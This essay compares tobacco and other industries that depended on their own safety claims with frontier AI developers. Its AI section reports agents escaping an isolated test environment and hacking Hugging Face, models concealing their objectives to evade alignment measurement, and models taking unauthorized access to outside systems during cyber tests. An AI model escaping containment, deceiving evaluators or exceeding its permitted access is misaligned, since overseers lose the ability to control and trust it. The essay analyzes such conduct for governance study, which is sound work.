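# Industries That Depended on Their Own Safety Claims, as Precedents for AI Developers

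## What it means to depend on one's own safety claims

Some companies sell products that can hurt many people, and can keep selling them only while others accept the company's own account of the danger. Cigarette makers, producers of leaded gasoline, nuclear utilities, drug companies and aircraft manufacturers have all been in this position. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), are now in it too. In each industry, officials, insurers, investors or customers had to decide how much to trust a company that knew more than they did and would lose money if they stopped trusting it. The older industries are useful to study because outsiders have had time to find out which of the claims were true.

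### Licenses, permission and the claims beneath them

A legal license is a permit, certificate or approval that a company must have to sell or operate. A bus company, for instance, needs an operator's permit before it may carry schoolchildren. Public permission is the informal acceptance by voters, officials, customers and staff that lets a business continue. The bus company also depends on parents being willing to put their children on board. A safety claim is load-bearing if the company would lose its license, market, funding or legal protection by withdrawing it. If the bus company says that a mechanic checks the brakes every week and later has to withdraw that claim, it may lose its permit, school contract and insurance. It could withdraw a claim that its seats are comfortable with little consequence.

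Writers on business usually call public permission a "social license to operate". The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* (2018) describes it as resting on trust and confidence, which a company wins slowly and loses easily. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, traces the phrase to the mid-1990s and cites a 1997 World Bank chapter reporting that some multinationals considered a social license just as necessary as their legal permits. Public permission and legal permits can also affect each other. In 1996 the deputy chairman of the Australian mining company BHP admitted that it had failed to understand communities along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, where its mining had led to litigation. When BHP applied for a diamond mining license in Canada, people from the Ok Tedi region spoke against the application in a two-year public review,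 but BHP still got the license.

### Why the maker knows most

In the ordinary course of business, a manufacturer learns about its product's dangers from tests and from complaints by customers and workers, and its engineers understand the production process better than any outsider. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) concludes that firms almost always know much more than government about these risks, and that an agency usually spends more money or time trying to get the same knowledge itself. When David Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, had government chemists look for added nicotine in cigarettes, hundreds of rounds of testing produced nothing useful. He soon got better information from inside the industry.

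Outsiders have good reason to rely on the maker's word, since often nobody else has the facts, but equally good reason to doubt it, since bad news exposes the maker to stricter rules, lost sales or lawsuits. The US Supreme Court described this problem in 1950, when it wrote of the power to get information from those "who best can give it and who are most interested in not doing so". Legal compulsion is of limited help, because an agency can demand only what the legislature has authorized, it has to know what to ask for, and firms tend to hand over little more than they are asked for.

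Competition does not reliably lead firms to disclose what they know about a hazard. Coglianese and colleagues model two firms that each choose whether to tell the regulator what they know, and each does best by matching the other's choice. If disclosure would hurt both equally, both stay silent without conspiring. This silence becomes unstable when the firms differ, for example when one can control the hazard more cheaply and would gain from a rule that burdens its rival. The model treats disclosure as all or nothing, so it does not cover a company that publishes only the favorable part of what it knows.

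A company may also prefer not to find out whether its product is safe. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) traces this partly to the burden of proof, the rule that decides whether the company must show that its product is safe or critics must show that it is harmful. In American injury suits, the victim generally has to prove that the product caused the harm, and a company that has run no studies has no damaging ones for the victim's lawyer to find. Favorable results bring the company little reward, because competitors can use them for free once it publishes them.

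One of Wagner's examples is toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous illness that government epidemiologists linked to tampons in 1980. According to evidence in a later lawsuit, Johnson & Johnson had received 150 complaints of the more serious kind in the preceding five years. A California appeals court found that, up to the trial, the company had not studied whether tampons had any connection with vaginal infection. The epidemiologists asked manufacturers for safety research and received almost none. They then isolated the cause themselves in a second study that took three to four weeks, using information that anyone who looked could have found.

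### Four kinds of safety claim

Statements about safety differ in what they assert, and so in what evidence could test them.

The claim "no harm has been shown" may be true because the product is harmless or because nobody has looked properly. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against reading "not significant" as "no difference". By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than one time in twenty. A small study can miss a serious hazard. If a drug injures 1 user in 100, the chance that 300 test patients all escape injury is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A trial of 300 people with no injuries therefore cannot rule out, by the usual standard, an injury rate just under 1 in 100, which would mean nearly 10,000 injuries among a million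 users. Testing the claim requires knowing how many people the researchers followed, for how long and against what comparison group, and whether they could have detected a harm of the size that matters.

A company that says its risk is below a specific number commits itself to more than one that says only that its product is safe. The accident record can confirm or refute such a number for common injuries, but it is nearly always too short for rare disasters. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a type of machine suffers a disaster less than once in 10,000 years of operation, its operators would need about 30,000 machine-years without one, which would take a fleet of 100 machines 300 years. Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, and reviewers have to examine that calculation. For example, two backup pumps that each fail 1 time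 in 100 will fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if one flood can disable both pumps, flooding may add far more to the risk than faults in the pumps themselves. A reviewer therefore needs the data behind each failure rate and the list of accidents that the analysts considered, and can also check whether small failures have occurred as often as the model predicts.

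In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk. Companies must then show that they meet it, and outside bodies inspect them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. AI risk management, by contrast, relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

A company can truthfully say "we have controls in place" even if those controls do not work. An office may have a fire door, for example, that staff prop open every afternoon. The building plans show the door, but finding out whether it is kept shut takes an unannounced afternoon visit. Useful evidence comes from drills, records of past failures, and outsiders who try to defeat the control. Even a control that works as intended may be too weak for the hazard, so the claim also needs an estimate of the remaining risk.

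When a company says a problem will be solved by the time it matters, it is making a forecast that nobody can verify that day. A builder who sells houses before the town has laid the sewer is doing the same. A careful buyer would ask whether anyone has built such a sewer before, who is paying for it, when it is due under the contract, and whether families will move in even if it is late. The last question probably matters most. If the builder has promised that nobody will move in without a sewer, a delay costs the builder money; otherwise the residents bear the consequences. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, a promise to stop or restrict an activity if stated evidence of danger appears. Its value depends on who decides whether the condition has been met and whether anyone can enforce it.

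People easily mistake one of these claims for another. Customers who hear that no study has found harm may assume that someone has measured the risk and found it small, and the company's spokesman has little reason to correct them.

### Lying, sincere error and self-persuasion

A false safety claim may come from someone who knows it is false, or from someone who weighed the evidence fairly but got the answer wrong because the evidence was incomplete or misleading. It may also come from self-persuasion, in which the speaker believes the claim partly because they have had to argue for it.

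Experiments suggest that people persuade themselves with very little incentive to do so. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 professional auditors. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, and the second 21 percent. In a second experiment, volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a business and then privately estimated its value. They earned a cash bonus if they came close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Agents paid a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or a low price, also showed the bias. The agents realized that their role had influenced them, but on average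 they put the effect at less than $1 million.

Competitive debaters make a cleaner test, because tournament organizers assign them a side at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 of them at four international competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, debaters were more likely to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that their side had the stronger case. Listening to the opposing arguments for an hour did not remove the effect. Raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros did not measurably reduce the bias in factual beliefs. The effects were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and around a fifth of the average in laboratory studies.

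None of the subjects in these experiments was certifying a drug or a reactor, and Moore and colleagues concede that theirs faced no punishment for fraud, whereas a real auditor would. But a safety manager may defend the same product for twenty years. It is reasonable to expect self-persuasion inside companies that depend on their safety claims, though the experiments cannot show how much.

The right remedy depends on why a safety claim is false. Liars know the truth, so penalties can deter them, and subpoenas and whistleblower protection can expose what they know. Sincere error calls for better research and prompt reporting of accidents, and harsh punishment may make matters worse if it teaches staff to keep quiet. Penalties also do little against self-persuasion, because people cannot correct for a bias without knowing how large it is. Moore and colleagues raise this objection to the Sarbanes-Oxley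 Act of 2002, which increased American criminal penalties for accounting fraud. They would rather ensure that whoever judges the accounts does not also serve the company. Where a company has avoided looking for harm, as in Wagner's examples, the natural remedy is to move the burden of proof to the company and require tests before sale.

Internal documents are the best way to tell lying from self-deception. A liar's private memos contradict his public statements, while an executive who has persuaded himself that the product is safe writes much the same thing in both. A large company can easily contain both a chemist who has seen the bad result and a spokesman who honestly believes there is none.

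### Five questions

The same five questions apply to a cigarette maker and to an aircraft manufacturer, and the answers make the two comparable.

1. What did the company claim? The exact wording matters, because a company can defend "no harm has been shown" long after "the product is safe" has become untenable.
2. What hung on the claim? A company that would lose its license by admitting an error has more reason to resist the evidence than one that would lose a few sales.
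3. Who held the evidence? Outsiders may have had the data, or the means to produce them, or only the company's summary.
4. How quickly would harm show? Wagner contrasts hidden injuries from chemicals with a building that collapses on people. Everyone can see the collapse, whereas a disease that appears decades after exposure leaves the maker's claim standing in the meantime.
5. What eventually checked the claim? It may have been a regulator, a court, an independent scientist, an insider with documents, or the accident itself.

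The answers have to describe what people knew, or could have found out, at the time. With hindsight almost any warning looks clear.

### What a precedent can support

One well-documented case can establish that something is possible. If experienced engineers once sincerely believed a false safety claim, then experience doesn't rule out that mistake. A case can also show the steps that led to a failure, and its lesson applies to a new industry to the extent that the same steps are present there. For example, if a false claim survived because only the maker had the test results, that history is relevant to any industry where only makers have the test results, even if the product is very different.

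Historical analogies depend less on close resemblance than their critics often assume. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some borrowed concepts, some used failed policies as warnings, and some pointed to drastic proposals that governments had once taken seriously. None of these uses requires AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike, and a difference between them can be informative when it explains why a rule that suited one would fail for the other. Hatz also lists the standard cautions: nobody can rerun history with one thing changed, there is often only one case to study, and the surviving record may be biased.

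Choosing cases by their bad outcomes also distorts the findings. Suppose 80 of 100 companies make their safety claims with great confidence and 20 make them cautiously, and one in ten of each group later has a disaster. A historian who studies only the ten disasters finds eight confident companies and two cautious ones, and may well conclude that confidence leads to disaster, even though the disaster rate was the same in both groups. Famous failures leave fuller records too, because lawsuits and public inquiries open files that would otherwise stay closed, while a company whose claim was true seldom has to show anyone how it knew.

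Merrell Dow, the maker of the pregnancy nausea drug Bendectin, did very little safety testing, all of it after sales had begun, and courts at first held the company liable for birth defects. Wagner lists Merrell Dow among the manufacturers that resisted research, but adds that later evidence showed the drug causes birth defects extremely rarely, if at all. A history based only on the early verdicts would have counted Bendectin as a harmful product, though it appears to be safe. Poor testing is therefore not enough to show that a product is harmful.

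A fair set of precedents therefore has to include safety claims that held up and false ones that outsiders caught early. For each failure, it also has to include evidence on whether companies that avoided disaster had behaved the same way. Drug approval and the peer inspection of American nuclear plants are two places to look for such comparisons.

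## What AI developers claim and what rests on it

Frontier AI developers make three main safety claims. They say that the models now on sale carry little risk of catastrophe and that their safeguards are adequate. They also say, or at least assume in their plans, that alignment can keep pace with capability. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. The United States requires no permit to release an AI model, so a developer that withdrew one of these claims would not lose a license, whereas a drug company might. The developer could still lose customers, staff and political goodwill, and it can be taken to court over a false claim.

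### The three claims

Anthropic has argued at length that its current models are low risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025 might act on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

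Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its argument about sabotage partly on what the company expected before testing. Those expectations came from experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The rest of the argument is based on pre-release tests, in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. By August the report had grown to 186 pages. According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

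These reports cover existing models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has called the risk from current models low while putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The two statements are compatible because the second concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But a customer who hears only that the models are low risk may not realize how soon that assurance could stop applying. Experience with earlier models also becomes a weaker guide the more a new model differs from them.

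When an AI developer says it has safeguards in place, the truth of the claim depends on where those safeguards apply. Anthropic defended its safeguards after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of new models. OpenAI also has safeguards on the models it sells, but in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes them while it trains and experiments. If that is right, a developer's statement about safeguards could be true of the models it sells but not of those in its laboratory.

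Developers seldom promise outright that alignment will keep pace with capability. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. It says it will grade itself on them in public, but that they are "not hard commitments". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). By his account, the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan must either believe that alignment will advance just as fast or be ready to stop.

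### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic qualified all three claims when it wrote for investors. On October 26, 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. SpaceX, a rival developer, had 38 pages of risk factors. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival.

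Anthropic's admission about measurement is the most damaging to the low-risk claim. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The February risk report relied heavily on such measurements. A test that finds no dangerous goals is good evidence only if it would have found them had they been there, and some models can now recognize when someone is testing them.

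Anthropic also disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

Anthropic conceded that its models might improve "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, pairs this with the company's admission that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to widen the gap it warns about. The company also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, but said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

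Anthropic also doubted that insurance could cover a catastrophe. It wrote that any single insurer might lack the capacity, and that the whole industry together might lack it too. Victims or governments would bear any loss above what insurers can pay. Insurers also have limited reason to investigate the worst risks, because their own losses stop at the policy limit.

Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks they play the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it also understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild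 compared with the views of Anthropic's own leaders. Anthropic warns only that a catastrophe is possible, whereas Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

Securities law requires companies to disclose material risks in a prospectus. Disclosure also protects them, because shareholders who lose money have a weaker case if the company told them what might happen. Even so, Anthropic raised the possibility of disaster in a document meant to sell its shares, whereas cigarette makers spent decades disputing the evidence of harm.

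### Who relies on the claims

Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though its prospectus warned of existential risks. The company raised $81.3 billion, and on November 19, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Investors evidently did not need an assurance that future AI would be safe. Their investment still depends on Anthropic continuing to sell its current models, and the company told them that safety incidents could bring regulation and damage its reputation.

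Business customers matter more directly. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts them by stressing how seriously it takes safety, and a small number of them supply a large part of its revenue. A customer who buys this year's model mainly needs its current safeguards to work, and can change supplier if they don't.

Safety restrictions can also drive a customer away. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, it warned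 that the dispute might lead other customers to delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The claim about the future probably matters most to recruits, because people who join a company out of fear of AI have a particular reason to care whether the company would stop. In the commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic of Anthropic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast". This is one critic's recollection, and it doesn't show how many employees would leave if they stopped believing the promise.

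Political tolerance depends on all three claims and on other companies' conduct. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault.

The evidence supports only rough judgments about how much hangs on each claim:

| Claim | Legal license | Investors | Business customers | Recruits | Political tolerance |
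|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current models are low risk | No permit at stake | Much, because sales depend on it | Much | Some | Much |
| Safeguards are adequate | No permit at stake, but a false claim can bring a lawsuit | Much, through sales and liability | Much, as a selling point | Some | Much |
| Alignment can keep pace | No permit at stake | Little so far | Little | Much | Some |

### How safety statements became grounds for lawsuits

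In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a research environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California says that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

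State officials reacted quickly. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama opened an investigation later that month.

Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, alleging that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* presents the suit as the first of its kind by a state. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were suing over the chatbot by mid-November. They allege that it hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached users toward suicide or violence.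 OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". He also cites assurances that the company monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. The quoted phrase is the state's summary, not OpenAI's wording. The difference may matter at trial, because a promise to monitor models is weaker than a promise to watch them constantly.

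According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but would not describe all the incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

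OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said that since the incident it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for finding and disclosing misaligned behavior. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office. None of this addresses the allegation about what OpenAI told the public before July. No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

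Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. To prove deception under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to mislead the public, without having to establish how dangerous frontier AI is. In a country without a licensing system, this lets officials test a safety claim, but only after the company has made it and usually only after something has gone wrong.

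The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has a similar power over unfair and deceptive practices. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating possible violations and reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

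Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have instead based a lawsuit on the developers' warnings. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They quote executives on the end of the world, cite Anthropic's doubts about insurance, and accept that the companies are right about the danger. They argue that the companies know this and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

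So a developer may be accused of deception if it reassures the public, and if it warns the public, it supplies evidence that it knew the risk. Wagner found that injury law rewarded manufacturers for not studying their products, and these suits could likewise encourage developers to publish less. But publishing less can also count against a developer. Bonta faults OpenAI for an alleged lack of transparency, which he says leaves the true extent of the violations unknown.

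### Outside checks

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that made auditors more lenient in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

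METR, which reviewed the 2025 sabotage report, is an independent evaluator, meaning an outside body that examines a developer's models or safety practices and reports its own findings. Anthropic has given it access much like an employee's. This partly solves the problem that only the maker has the facts, because an evaluator with that access can pursue questions that a published report leaves open. METR also reported redactions, and readers who cannot see the missing passages have to trust METR or Anthropic that those passages would not change the conclusion.

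METR's independence is also open to question because Anthropic controls its access, and an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Refusing payment may not remove this bias, since Moore and colleagues found bias even in agents paid a flat fee. Still, METR has questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, a dispute that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if the law guaranteed their access and their right to publish.

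OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025 as part of an agreement with California attorney general Rob Bonta, KQED reports. The agreement was binding and included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) in the newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites Politico. These safety promises supported something like a legal license, because OpenAI wanted official clearance for its new structure. The agreement did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. A committee that reviewed only finished models would have acted too late to prevent it.

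### The promise to pause

A developer can also bind itself with a conditional commitment. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and many people took it as a promise to pause if safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls the pause implicit in the policy's logic. Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

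In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the unilateral commitment to stop. Its policy now separates the steps it will take regardless of what competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. The revised policy does require Anthropic to publish regular risk reports.

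The argument is persuasive if rivals are close behind and less careful, but it applies equally well at any level of danger. As long as one competitor is willing to continue, it gives Anthropic a reason to continue too, however bad its own test results. Under the old policy, a bad result was supposed to be enough to halt development, whereas a pause now depends on an agreement that no single company can bring about.

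In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if global competitors agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz finds the same condition in the prospectus, which says that Anthropic will unilaterally accept evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only together with the industry.

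### Building while warning

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers said that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the withdrawn pause commitment. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably signed for quite different reasons.

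Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI but argues that others will build it anyway, so it is better to have a cautious company among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models and influence both competitors and governments. The founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), which is critical of this strategy, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

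In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short even in describing the danger. Soares says that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

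Other critics accuse Anthropic of the opposite fault, "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them frighteningly powerful. The successful share sale fits that suspicion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that investors expected large profits and discounted the warnings. The warnings have also given the company's opponents material for a lawsuit, which a company issuing them purely as marketing would have tried to avoid.

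Mowshowitz's verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard alignment is. If it mainly takes care and competent work, a company with a relatively strong safety culture may manage it; if it is much harder than that, being better than the competition will not be enough. CA23 understands Anthropic's strategy as getting ahead, stopping at the most capable AI it can still control, and spending its lead on alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. Unless its rivals agreed to wait, Anthropic would have a few weeks to solve alignment before one of them caught up.

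## Tobacco: disputing the evidence of harm

For more than forty years, American cigarette makers told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful. They needed no safety license, so they had none to lose, but admitting the danger would have driven away customers, invited regulation, and weakened their defense against lawsuits from sick smokers.

### The evidence of 1950 to 1953

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, coal smoke or tobacco. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) investigated tobacco with a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one, they questioned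 a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital.

Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the cancer patients. That figure is imprecise, because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tries. The risk also rose with the amount smoked. By a rough estimate, someone who smoked 20 cigarettes a day had 26 times a non-smoker's risk, and someone who smoked 35 had 49 times a non-smoker's risk.

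The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have recorded more smoking for them without meaning to. Doll and Hill could check this, because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 other patients had the disease. The smoking habits they recorded for those patients were like those of the other patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer.

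In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results the same year. According to Doll and Hill's summary, 1.3 percent of Wynder and Graham's 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against an estimated 14.6 percent of comparable hospital patients. A fair-minded skeptic could still have questions, because the cancer patients in the British study reported inhaling slightly less often than the other patients, 62 percent against 67. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, drew attention to this puzzling result.

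In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and 44 percent of the mice developed skin cancer. The experiment showed that the smoke contained something that could cause cancer, which interviews could not have shown, although mouse skin is a poor model for a human lung.

### The industry's joint answer

On December 15, 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They feared for the survival of their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*, and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton for help. They agreed that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), an appeals court ruling that summarizes the evidence from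 a later trial.

Any one company could have profited by breaking that agreement, and Coglianese and colleagues expect silence to be unstable in that situation. In 1953, one research director remarked how wonderful it would be to make the first "cancer-free cigarette". That temptation probably explains why the companies needed an explicit agreement.

On January 4, 1954, a group that included tobacco manufacturers and growers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people. They said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that "we believe the products we make are not injurious to health," according to the text in PBS Frontline's *A Frank Statement*. They also promised to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board with no interest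 in the cigarette business.

The signers argued that the statistics could apply "with equal force to any one of many other aspects of modern life". That would have been a fair reply to a graph of cigarette sales and cancer deaths rising together, since car ownership was rising too. But it doesn't explain why Doll and Hill, who compared people in the same country in the same years, found that those with lung cancer smoked more.

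"Proof" was the advertisement's most useful word. The companies never said what evidence they would accept as proof, so they could stand by the claim whatever a study found.

Some of the signers may have been sincere. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, said that in 1953 many of the industry's officials expected research to clear cigarettes. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later tried the companies, accepted in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964. But she found that the companies had privately recognized the link to disease while publicly denying it.

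### What the companies' scientists wrote

Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers on smoking and cancer in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of them believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1961 memorandum at Liggett and Myers listed cancer-causing materials in cigarette tobacco. Another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote in 1962 that much of the company's data on smoke remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material that the company might patent.

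The following year, Reynolds assured a schoolteacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

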